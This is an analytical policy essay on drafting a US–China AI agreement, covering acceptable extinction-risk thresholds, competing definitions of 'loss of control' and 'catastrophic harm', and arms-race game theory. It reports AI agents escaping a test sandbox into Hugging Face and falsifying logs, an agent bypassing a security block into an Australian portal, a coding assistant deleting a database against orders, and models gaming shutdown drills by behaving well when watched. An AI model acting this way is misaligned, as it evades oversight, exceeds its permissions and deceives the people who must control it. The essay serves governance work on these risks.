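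Even if everyone agreed on the probability, they would still have to decide what risk is worth taking. In a simplified case, the only choice is between never building advanced AI and building it now. Eight billion people have an average of 40 years left to live. If AI goes well, better medicine raises that average to 80. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once.

Without AI, the 8 billion people now alive have on average 40 years of life left, or 320 billion years in total. If AI succeeds, they have 80 years each, or 640 billion in total. With a probability *p* of extinction, the expected total is (1 − *p*) × 640 billion, which is more than 320 billion whenever *p* is below 50%. So a person who counts only those now alive, and wants to maximize their total expected years of life, should accept a 49% risk of extinction.

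Now suppose we also count a trillion future people, who would live 80 years each with or without AI but would never exist if humanity died out. They add 80,000 billion years to both totals, making them 80,320 billion without AI and 80,640 billion if AI succeeds. The gamble is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*) × 80,640 is more than 80,320, so *p* must be below 320 ÷ 80,640, or about 0.4%. The benefit is still 320 billion years, but the total at risk is 126 times as large.

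| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| Only the eight billion people now alive count | 50% |
| A trillion future people also count, and gain nothing from AI | 0.4% |
| Only 100 billion future people count, and gain nothing | 3.7% |
| A trillion future people count, and AI gives people now alive 1,400 years each | 12% |
| A trillion future people count, and AI doubles their lives too | 50% |
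| A trillion future people count and gain nothing, but without AI there is a 1% chance of extinction that AI would remove | 1.4% |

The limit on acceptable risk depends most on the number of future people, but the table shows that caring about them isn't enough to determine it. If AI would also double their lifespans, the limit goes back up to 50%. If humanity faces other dangers that AI could remove, such as engineered pandemics, the limit rises by roughly the risk they pose. Successionists would raise it further, since they count a civilisation of machines as part of the future.

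The example also gives a year of life the same value whoever gets it, which hides a conflict between old and young. If success gives everyone 80 more years, a woman with five years left gains by accepting any risk below 94%. Her great-grandson, who expects another 70 years, should refuse any risk above 12.5%. President Trump, at 80, and Xi, at 73, are closer to her position than to his.

### Jones on growth and Bostrom on timing

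AI could make people richer as well as lengthen their lives. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for greater wealth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction each year it runs, and a planner decides when to switch it off permanently. Each additional year makes people richer, but the richer they are, the more they lose if they die.

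The acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income improves life by the same amount, the planner runs AI for 40 years, by which time people are about 55 times richer and the accumulated risk of extinction is about a third. If each doubling improves life only half as much as the one before, the planner switches AI off after four or five years, when people are roughly 57% richer and the accumulated risk is about 4%. Economists consider both assumptions reasonable, but the tolerable risk differs between them by a factor of eight.

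When Jones allowed AI to reduce deaths from other causes, the tolerable risk rose greatly, as Bostrom notes in his paper on the subject. This is because extra years of life lose their appeal more slowly than extra consumption does.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, concentrates on those medical benefits and considers only people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" rather than to Russian roulette, since nearly everyone now alive will die within decades without it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. By the formula used above, launching immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the risk of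 universal death is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching, but Bostrom's main question is how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Every day, 170,000 people die of disease, ageing and other causes, and an earlier launch might prevent some of these deaths. In most of his scenarios the best delay is no more than a few years. A long delay makes sense when the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow but still useful. If research is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is hopeless, waiting achieves little. Bostrom suggests moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

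Bostrom's earlier case for putting existential risk first counted all the people who might ever live. His new paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves them out, and the difference shows how much the acceptable level of risk depends on whose lives are counted. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong post expected people to use it as a general argument for developing AI faster, and a reply defended studying this one moral stance as part of a more complicated view. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who at 58 has more to gain from a cure for ageing than most people do, called arguments for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

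A more specific weakness of the surgery comparison is that it leaves out consent. A patient may choose a dangerous operation, but a surgeon may not operate on a whole town without consent because its average resident would live longer. If the launch went wrong, people who would have refused the gamble would die along with those who wanted it. For that reason, a Kantian or a contractualist can accept every number in Bostrom's paper and still reject the launch.

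Who makes the decision is also a problem. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that accepting risks of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Better safety techniques might then fail to make anyone safer. If a developer is willing to run a 10% risk and a new technique halves the danger of its current system, the developer may build a more powerful system that brings the risk back to 10%.

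People who set different limits on risk can still sometimes agree to wait. On the Effective Altruism Forum post's figures, a year's delay is worthwhile for people now alive if it cuts the risk by about 0.8 percentage points. Someone who counts the trillion future people would wait a year for a cut of less than 0.01 points. If safety research is making rapid progress, both will want to wait, even though the person who counts only people now alive would accept a 49% risk if the choice were now or never. They will disagree when progress is slow, so a shared measure of progress would be almost as useful to negotiators as a shared limit on risk.

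### What the public accepts, and the limits for reactors and aircraft

Opinion polls do not show how much risk people would accept. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten American adults think it extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control, and that 64% think AI is developing too fast. The poll did not ask what chance of losing control they would accept. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which suggests that they would tolerate some risk but does not show how much.

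Older research on other technologies is more informative. The engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), used accident statistics to estimate that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those that others impose on them. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), asked 76 people in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies. The respondents judged the existing risk of most of them too high. Advanced AI is a risk that a few companies impose on everybody. If Starr was right, people would accept much less of it than a calculation of average life expectancy would justify.

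Engineers already use numerical limits for imposed risks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. Aviation authorities want each type of failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats one in 10,000 a year as the highest risk of death that an industrial activity should normally impose on a member of the public.

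Some estimates of the risk from AI are far above these limits. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is one in 2,000 a year, which is five times the American limit for reactor core damage, and core damage usually kills nobody. Hubinger's 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, or 100 times the limit. IDM reports that many risk-management frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable". By contrast, the 0.4% from the worked example, spread over a century, is one in 25,000 a year, which is below the core-damage limit.

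Negotiators can't simply copy the risk limits for nuclear reactors. Regulators derive those limits from thousands of years of combined reactor operation and records of how often pumps and valves fail, and nobody has similar records for superintelligence. The limits also apply to one reactor or one type of failure. If governments approved 1,000 AI systems and each had an independent 0.1% chance of ending humanity, the chance that at least one did so would be 63%. A useful limit for AI therefore has to cover all approved systems together.

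Some countries also require accidents that kill more people to be less likely, but those rules don't work for human extinction. Under a Dutch guideline for hazardous plants, an accident that kills ten times as many people is acceptable only if it is 100 times less likely. Extended to eight billion deaths, the guideline would allow about one extinction in 60 thousand billion billion years. Asteroids large enough to wipe out most species hit the Earth far more often than that.

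### Three ways to agree without a number

*Capability thresholds* replace the probability of a disaster with something that testers can observe. The parties list abilities that no system may have without approval, such as copying itself onto computers that its operators don't control, or designing its own successor without supervision. A government that puts the risk at 1% and one that puts it at 30% could approve the same list. They would still disagree about how much margin to leave, because a system may be able to do more than it shows in tests, and a cautious government would want the line set far short of the dangerous ability. The parties must also decide what happens when a system crosses the line. If it may go ahead with "adequate safeguards", the rule is vague unless they define "adequate".

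The parties could instead impose *a duty to show safety*, which would bar a developer from proceeding until it has made the case that its system is safe. Regulators already require this for new medicines. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, seemed to want something similar when he told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that it was not acceptable to deploy dangerous models that "could evade human control". Such a duty suits cases where nobody can estimate the risk, because uncertainty counts against going ahead. Even the Nordic experts who refused to give a number could support it.

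Disagreement about acceptable risk reappears when a treaty sets a standard of proof for safety. No developer can prove that a disaster is impossible, so a government that demands certainty has in effect banned the technology. People who consider even a 10% risk unacceptable want a treaty to do this, but another government might sign the same text expecting most applications to succeed. A panel that must be 99% sure the technology is safe accepts a risk of up to 1%, even if the treaty gives no percentage. A duty to prove safety also leaves out what is lost through delay, which Bostrom thinks matters most.

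*Delegation* leaves the decision to a technical body, such as the joint committee that Wong proposed. The body can revise its judgement every few months, which is more often than diplomats can revise a treaty. But a panel drawn at random from the respondents to the 2024 survey would split almost evenly over whether the risk is at least 10%, so the result would depend on who appointed its members. It would depend as much on the voting rule, because the most cautious member sets the acceptable risk if every member must approve a system, and the most optimistic member sets it if every member must agree to block one. Scientists have no special authority over how many future people should count. The body can reasonably estimate the risk, but governments should decide how much of it to accept.

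### Replacing "could" in the sample clause

The three methods work better together because the list of capabilities can determine when the rule applies, the technical body can decide individual cases, and the duty to show safety can determine what happens until it does. With "could" removed, the clause might read: "No state will permit an AI system with an ability on the agreed list until the joint panel finds that the system will not cause human extinction or escape human control."

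The panel would still need a standard of proof, and it is better to set a number in an annex than to leave it to the panel's private judgement. A risk of one in 10,000 a year for all approved systems together would be a defensible starting point, because it comes from existing practice for imposed risks. It amounts to about 1% over a century, which is stricter than any limit that follows from counting only people now alive, but looser than the 0.4% limit that follows from counting a trillion more people.

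No panel could certify a risk that small today, so the clause would at first work as a ban on the listed abilities. Governments that expect safety research to advance quickly could treat it as a short pause. Those that expect little progress would see it as an indefinite ban, and would sign only if the annex set a date for reviewing the list and the risk limit. They could also keep the list short, since a system with none of the listed abilities would need no approval.

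## Wording "loss of control" and "catastrophic harm"

A panel that applies the sample clause has to decide whether an AI system will "escape human control". Officials in Washington, Brussels and Beijing already use similar phrases for quite different events. Negotiators could agree on one meaning or leave the phrase vague so that everyone can sign.

### When vague wording helps

Diplomats usually credit Henry Kissinger, who ran much of American foreign policy under Presidents Nixon and Ford, with the term *constructive ambiguity*, meaning deliberately vague wording. His best-known example is the communiqué that the United States and China issued in Shanghai in February 1972. In it, the United States "acknowledges" that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintain that there is one China and that Taiwan belongs to it, without saying whether it agreed. The Chinese text of the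 1979 communiqué establishing diplomatic relations used a verb closer to "recognises", while the English text kept "acknowledges".

This vagueness was useful because neither government had to do anything about Taiwan's status immediately, and both wanted to cooperate against the Soviet Union. It gave them decades to trade and get used to each other, though they still disagree about Taiwan.

Vague wording can also work if somebody has the job of making it precise later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required inspections wherever a country imported equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing nuclear material, but didn't list any equipment. A committee of exporting countries published a list in 1974 without renegotiating the treaty. The joint panel could do the same for AI if the parties agreed beforehand to accept its definitions.

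Ambiguous wording is dangerous when a government can act on its own reading before anyone settles what the words mean. The Basic Principles that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 led to years of accusations that one side was seeking "unilateral advantage". The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had a similar weakness, because its negotiators dealt only briefly with defences based on future technology. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the treaty allowed the development and testing of such defences in space. Earlier administrations had understood it to forbid this, and the Soviet Union and many US senators objected.

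An AI agreement would be open to the same trick, since the technology changes quickly and a looser reading becomes more tempting as a system becomes more useful. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a December 2025 discussion in which 76 experts from 16 countries expected governments and companies to invoke national security and claim that superficial human oversight satisfied a red line. For example, an officer who has four seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is formally in control but has little time to judge it.

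### Five definitions of loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) quote five recent texts that define loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* is a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. The EU Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply with the European Union's AI Act. Researchers from several countries wrote the *Singapore Consensus* to set priorities for safety research. Chinese and Western scientists signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025. The fifth text is a bill that US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in 2025.

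| Text | Capability assumed | Can people recover control? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report (2025 edition) | General-purpose AI, at no particular level | No "clear path" to it | Not stated |
| EU Code of Practice | A general-purpose model, possibly one already on sale | Possibly | Not in the definition, but the Code covers only risks with a significant impact on the EU market |
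| Singapore Consensus | "Advanced AI systems such as AGI" | No "clear path" to it | Not stated |
| Shanghai statement | General-purpose AI, at no particular level | Not mentioned | "Catastrophic and existential risks" |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any AI system | Possibly | Harm to humanity, though perhaps only for one item on its list |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.

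Small differences in wording can change what counts as loss of control. The EU Code refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The "or" means that losing one of these abilities is enough, so a model that ignores instructions but shuts down on command could count. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lists several kinds of disobedience, including operating beyond the intended scope, and ends with behaving unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity". The bill covers only disasters if those last words apply to the whole list, but if they apply only to the last item, it also covers a chatbot that does something minor outside its intended scope.

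Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found no common definition of loss of control in writing about AI. Definitions from other industries didn't help, because in aviation the phrase can mean that a plane has left its flight path, and in cybersecurity that someone has seen personal data without permission. Writers on AI also disagree about how capable a system must be for people to lose control of it. Some write about superintelligence, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

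One of their examples is a coding assistant that wiped a company's database after its user had told it not to change anything. Read broadly, the EU Code would count this as loss of control, because the user couldn't reliably direct the system. The International AI Safety Report would not, because regaining control was easy.

They therefore proposed three degrees of loss of control. To find the boundaries between them, they read 130 works and found 40 stories about losing control of AI, 12 of which were detailed enough to estimate the economic cost.

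- A *deviation* causes limited harm and is easy to stop. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 US government assessment of which events matter nationally. Stix and colleagues don't count deviations as loss of control.
- A *bounded* loss of control does great damage, but people eventually contain it, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 stories were of this kind.
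- A *strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. The other four stories were in this category, and all of them ended in human extinction.

The three degrees are a good way to sort incidents, but they don't provide the definition that the survival minimum needs. Stix and colleagues meant to measure both how severe an event was and how hard it was to stop, but they used the same cost estimate for both. They also left human disempowerment out of their study because it was too uncertain. If an AI system permanently took power but kept people fed and comfortable, the economic cost might be small, but the minimum has to forbid this loss of control as well as extinction.

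### Who loses control, and how quickly

Most of these definitions bring to mind a machine escaping human control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between *active* loss of control, in which an AI system undermines the people in charge, and *passive* loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Either can happen suddenly or over years.

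CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) retells a CNN report that shows how passive loss of control might begin. American forces were preparing to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report said it carried nuclear material. Just before they acted, an officer checked the report and found that an analyst had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The chatbot hadn't disobeyed anyone, and humans would still have made every decision if the officer had trusted the report, but they would have boarded the ship because of the chatbot's mistake.

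A red line is hard to apply to a gradual loss of control, since there may be no day on which anybody crosses it. Barrett and colleagues also point out that some writers consider losing control a harm in itself, while most consider it a hazard that may lead to harm. A treaty has to choose between these views. Under the first, a state is in breach as soon as control is lost, even if nobody gets hurt, while under the second it can argue that nothing bad has happened yet.

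In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that people discuss losing control without explaining what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control even if no AI system gains any, because AI can disrupt something they depend on, such as the food supply. Control is also relative to who has it and at what level. A company may lose control of a product while its government and humanity keep control of everything that matters to them.

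This explains much of the confusion, but the definition is too broad for a red line. Many things stop people from achieving their goals, and Chin and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control in their sense has been possible for a long time. The useful part for a drafter is the question of who has lost control.

None of the five definitions comes from the Chinese government, but China's internet regulator included loss of control in an AI safety framework in September 2024, according to NDTV's *Explained*. The framework described a future AI that might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. A 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence. An American official relying on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill might count a deleted database as loss of control, while an official thinking of the Chinese scenario would not.

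### What counts as catastrophic harm

"Catastrophic" has the same problem, although American state law has at least put a number on it.

| Text | Size of the harm | Cause required | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | No number, only "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | The most significant capabilities of advanced AI models, whether people intend the harm or not | Political declaration, not binding |
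| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Expert help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | The same threshold as California's | Much the same as California's | Law, with its main duties starting in January 2027 |

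The Bletchley Declaration came out of the first international summit on AI safety, in England, and both the United States and China signed it. Its vagueness was an example of Kissinger's "constructive ambiguity", because no signatory had to do anything that depended on what "catastrophic" meant. California's law needed a more precise definition because it requires large AI companies to assess catastrophic risks and publish how they manage them. New York's legislature originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, then adopted California's figure so that companies won't have to work with two.

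California's definition is still inexact because the law applies to a "foreseeable and material" risk of such an incident without saying how probable that is. The word "could" in the sample clause has the same problem. The threshold is also low for an international red line. A single airliner crash often kills more than 50 people, and the $100 billion loss that counted as catastrophic in the survey of 24 AI risks is 100 times California's figure.

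California also deals with loss of control separately. A developer must report any incident in which it loses control of one of its most advanced models and someone is killed or injured. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around safeguards, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it.

The most useful part of these laws for a survival minimum is their list of causes, which could supply entries for the agreed list of abilities. Their numerical threshold fits better in the separate agreement on mass death, where parties can compare it with the thresholds they use for other disasters.

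### The Hugging Face break-in under each definition

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The Hugging Face case is most clearly loss of control under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because the agents went beyond the scope their operators intended, though a company's lawyer could argue that they did no harm to humanity. Read literally, the EU Code also covers the case, since OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents. Stix and colleagues argue against reading the Code so broadly, because its rules concern *systemic* risks, which must significantly affect the European market and be able to spread widely. They doubt that it was meant for incidents that people can easily contain. The Hugging Face case is more serious than the deleted database in their example,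 so a European regulator could reasonably decide either way.

The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus define loss of control in a way that excludes the break-in, because people regained control. The Shanghai statement does not exclude such cases, and the agents probably were outside anyone's control for a time. But the break-in did not threaten a catastrophe, so it doesn't meet the Shanghai definition unless someone counts what the same agents might have done elsewhere.

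The incident meets only some of the criteria in California's law. It involved two of the listed causes, an unsupervised cyberattack and a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but there were no reported deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests $1 billion in property damage. Whether the rule on deception applies is less clear, because the agents falsified logs. The exception for tests may not apply, since OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and not their honesty, and the dispute would be about whether the deception showed a higher risk of catastrophe. New York's law would probably lead to the same conclusions once it takes effect, while the Bletchley Declaration sets no criteria to apply.

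On Apollo's scale, the incident was almost certainly a deviation, which does not count as loss of control. For Chin and colleagues, the answer depends on whose control is meant. OpenAI lost control of its agents and Hugging Face lost control of part of its platform, but humanity did not lose control of anything important.

These differences would matter as soon as two governments tried to report incidents to each other. Paul Triolo, a China specialist, told VOA that a likely reason for a notification would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that accidentally shut down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would fit Triolo's description if it crossed a border, but might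 not fit Chan's.

Without a shared threshold for reporting, each company decides which incidents to report. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was collecting Australian health data got past a security block and into a government portal. CCTV News reports that OpenAI noticed only in August, during a review, and emailed the Australian authorities on 10 September. Even with a well-run hotline, OpenAI could not have warned them until it noticed the incident.

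### "Super intelligence" and Liu Chong's shared terms

The United States and China use different names for the technology. After his talks with Xi in September 2026, Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" calling it "SUPER INTELLIGENCE". According to the Indian newspaper Mint, China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. The ministry said that China attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", but it continued to write "artificial intelligence". On 29 September Trump ordered the US government to adopt the new name. CCTV News quotes him as saying that "artificial" means fake, and that this technology is real.

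So far this has been harmless, because each government can call the talks what it likes and they still go ahead. But Washington now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, while researchers use "superintelligence" for something that, as far as anyone knows, does not exist yet. VOA, an American government broadcaster, already calls Hugging Face an "SI platform". In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents involving super intelligence models, according to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*. Those warnings would cover the Hugging Face break-in under the official American meaning, but nothing that has happened so far under the researchers' meaning. A treaty that banned "super intelligence" would be too broad under the American meaning, since it could be read as a ban on all AI, including spam filters.

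Translation adds to the difficulty. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes a warning in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, that AI might threaten human survival after an "intelligence explosion". Western researchers use that term for AI systems that rapidly improve themselves, but some Chinese readers take the journal's phrase, 智能爆发, more loosely to mean a burst of intelligence.

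Liu Chong proposes to start with the vocabulary. He directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The South China Morning Post reported his proposal at the end of September 2026, and the Korean journalist Choi summarises that report in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*. Liu thinks AI changes too quickly for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous. He wants a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes, rather than an abstract red line. He also wants terms that governments, companies and researchers in China and the United States understand in the same way.

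He suggests that the two countries agree on when a system's independent action becomes dangerous autonomy, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. They would not have to adopt the same industrial policy or share core technology, and the arrangement should survive even if their competition gets worse.

The Hugging Face case leaves Liu's first two questions open, so his proposal fits incident reporting well. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also recommends that the two countries establish a way to define urgent safety concerns. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, says in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that experts in both countries largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". A glossary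 could correct much of the framing, but it can't make the two governments prioritise the same risks.

There is a modest precedent. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI since October 2019, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*. Each institution published three reports on AI terms. Separate reports are useful because they let each institution explain its own usage, but an inspector would need a single text.

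Liu's case against red lines is weaker. A flexible response works when a problem grows slowly enough for people to react, but it is useless once nobody can stop the system. His third question also includes a red line, because "the point at which training must stop" is one. If the parties never set that point, neither will ever have to stop. Liu also wants American companies to lead in disclosing risks because their best models are closed to outsiders, so officials in Washington may suspect that the shared vocabulary is mainly a way to learn about American systems.

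His own institute still uses the phrase. Li Yan, who directs CICIR's work on technology and cybersecurity, wrote in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？* that China and the United States need a multilateral framework to cap their competition or draw "red lines" around it. She means limits on what rival countries may do to each other, whereas in this debate the term means limits on what AI systems may do, so "red line" probably belongs in the glossary too.

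### Rewriting "escape human control"

A better clause would keep the technology's name as it is and precisely define the event that would put a state in breach. It might read: "No state will permit an AI system with an ability on the agreed list until the joint panel finds that the system will not cause human extinction or become impossible for people to stop." An annex would then define when people can stop a system: "People can stop an AI system if some group of them, acting together, could shut down every running copy within seven days, without cutting off the power, food or medical care that people depend on."

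The phrase "some group of them" defines who has control without favouring any government, and it keeps Critch and Krueger's test. The annex leaves out "direct" and "correct", so a system that ignored instructions but could still be switched off would not breach it. That fault would be left to the developer and national regulators. "Every running copy" matters because switching off one machine achieves little if the system is also running on others.

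The seven-day threshold replaces "no clear path to regaining control", which experts could dispute at length. The number is arbitrary, like most speed limits, and the panel could change it. The threshold also makes the rule slightly stricter than a ban on permanent loss of control, because inspectors can't wait for proof that a loss is permanent.

The words about power, food and medical care cover gradual loss of control. Suppose a country handed its electricity grid and hospitals to one AI system and let the people who used to run them retire. Engineers could still switch the system off, but the government would never dare to let them. Under this wording, people would have lost the ability to stop the system even though it had never disobeyed. A government that wanted to use a listed system for such services would have to keep a way to run them without it.

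The panel could check part of this with drills in which a developer shuts a system down and the panel times it. A drill proves less if the system can detect that it is a drill. The Future Society's experts raised this problem, because a model may behave well under observation and pursue other goals afterwards. The annex would therefore have to let inspectors examine both the system's behaviour and the safeguards around it, such as who holds copies and which outside computers it can reach.

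Incidents like the one at Hugging Face would come under a second annex, where Liu's approach works best. Triolo's trigger is a good first entry because unauthorised access is easy to recognise. States would have to report any AI agent that enters a computer system in another member country without permission, however little damage it does. The panel could add entries as new kinds of incident appear. Reporting an incident would not be an admission of breach, because otherwise a government would have good reason to dispute the definition before reporting.

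## Giving each side a reason to keep the agreement

A precise clause makes clear what a government has promised, but the government can still break the promise if that seems safer or more profitable. A simple game between two states shows why this might happen even when breaking the promise could lead to human extinction.

### Three games with the same catastrophe

Suppose two rival states each choose whether to race ahead with the most dangerous AI systems or to hold back. Each would lose 100 points in a catastrophe. A state that races alone gains 4 points in wealth and power, and the other loses 4. If both race or both hold back, neither gains on the other. The chance of catastrophe is *p* if one state races and *q* if both do.

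A state that races alone expects 4 − 100*p* points, and its rival expects −4 − 100*p*. If both race, each expects −100*q*. If both hold back, each gets 0. The table shows one state's expected points for three pairs of the probabilities *p* and *q*.

| Chance of catastrophe | It races, rival holds back | Both hold back | Both race | It holds back, rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
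| *p* = 2%, *q* = 4% | 2 | 0 | −4 | −6 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| *p* = 5%, *q* = 8% | −1 | 0 | −8 | −9 | Do what the rival does |
| *p* = 10%, *q* = 15% | −6 | 0 | −15 | −14 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

In the first row, racing is better if the rival holds back (2 against 0) and also if the rival races (−4 against −6). Both states therefore race and end up with −4, although each would have got 0 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the nuclear arms race similarly. Each superpower feared a war that might destroy everyone, but it also saw the other's arsenal as a threat to its survival, so it kept building.

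The second row is an *assurance game*. Neither state wants to race alone, because the extra risk outweighs the prize. But neither wants to be the only one holding back, so a state that expects its rival to race will race too. In the third row, the danger is so great that a state does better not to race even if its rival does.

If its rival holds back, a state is tempted to race only if *p* is below 4%, since a 4% chance of losing 100 points cancels out the prize. If its rival is already racing, a state will join in only if *q* − *p*, the danger its own programme would add, is below 4%. Suppose *p* is 2% and *q* is 8%. Racing then pays if the rival holds back but not if the rival races, so each state has a reason to start first and frighten the other into holding back. Schelling recommended this kind of pressure in the Berlin crisis.

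Losing control is equally bad for both states in every row. In the earlier example of a government choosing between an agreement and a race, the decision depended on how much its leaders hated uncontrolled AI. Here it depends only on how likely each state thinks a catastrophe is and, in the second row, on what it expects its rival to do. If a state in that row thinks there is a chance *r* that its rival will race, it loses 9*r* points on average by holding back and 1 + 7*r* by racing. These losses are equal when *r* is 50%, so the state should hold back as long as it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

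The two governments may also disagree about the probabilities, as experts do. If one believes the first row and the other believes the third, the less worried government will race and expect to gain 2 points, while the more worried one will hold back and expect to lose 14. Because the more worried government does worse, each has some reason to hide how worried it is, which makes it harder for either to discover that the other would have agreed to stop.

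Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them more reason to keep an agreement. Suppose that any breach in the first row led to a permanent race from the following year. The cheat would gain 2 points once and then lose 4 every year, so cheating would leave a state worse off if it gives next year's points more than a third of the weight of this year's. But the threat of a race deters cheating only if the rival notices the breach and can still respond. It would not deter a government that expects the first superintelligence to settle the contest for good, because that government would expect no later rounds in which to lose points.

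### Sears on why great powers fail to act together

The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why great powers so often fail to act on dangers that threaten all of them. In security studies, leaders *securitise* an issue when they persuade people that it threatens survival and therefore justifies exceptional measures. *Macrosecuritisation* means doing this on behalf of something larger than a state, such as humanity. Sears presented his finished theory of "macrosecuritisation failure" at a conference in Montréal on the last day of his life, according to *Two meetings*, a tribute in the journal Global Policy.

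Sears thought the usual ways of keeping a country safe no longer suited existential threats. *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* describes states that rely on self-help, military force and the balance of power, even though their survival now depends on one another. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposed a policy of protecting humankind as a whole through mutual restraint and resilience. States would remain the main actors, together with global institutions. Another Global Policy tribute, *Nathan Sears*, lists artificial general intelligence among the dangers he had in mind.

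The game makes his argument more precise but also limits it. Self-help is a disaster in the first row and a risk in the second, but in the third even a purely selfish state holds back. So great powers don't have to care about humanity to protect it, but they do have to believe that the danger is large.

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons shows how the second kind of game can go wrong. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would run all dangerous nuclear work, with no veto to protect violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Each government was asking the other to hold back alone. They never agreed, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

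Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, explain that failure and the climate negotiations of 1987–1992 differently. They argue that if leaders admitted that humanity's time might run out, they would call the system of sovereign states into question. Leaders therefore tend to "eternalize" the threat, treating it as something humanity can live with indefinitely. In the game, this would lower leaders' estimates of *p* and *q* without making anyone safer, and could move both states from the third row to the first.

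Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, examines why nuclear states keep weapons that endanger everyone. One reason is that the weapons also protect the states that own them. Lewis-Jones suggests that great powers could escape this contradiction by returning to "common security", in which rivals treat each other's safety as part of their own. Advanced AI might create the same difficulty. Once a government relies on a dangerous AI system for its defence, giving it up would feel like disarming, so an agreement is probably easier to reach before then.

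### What a treaty can change

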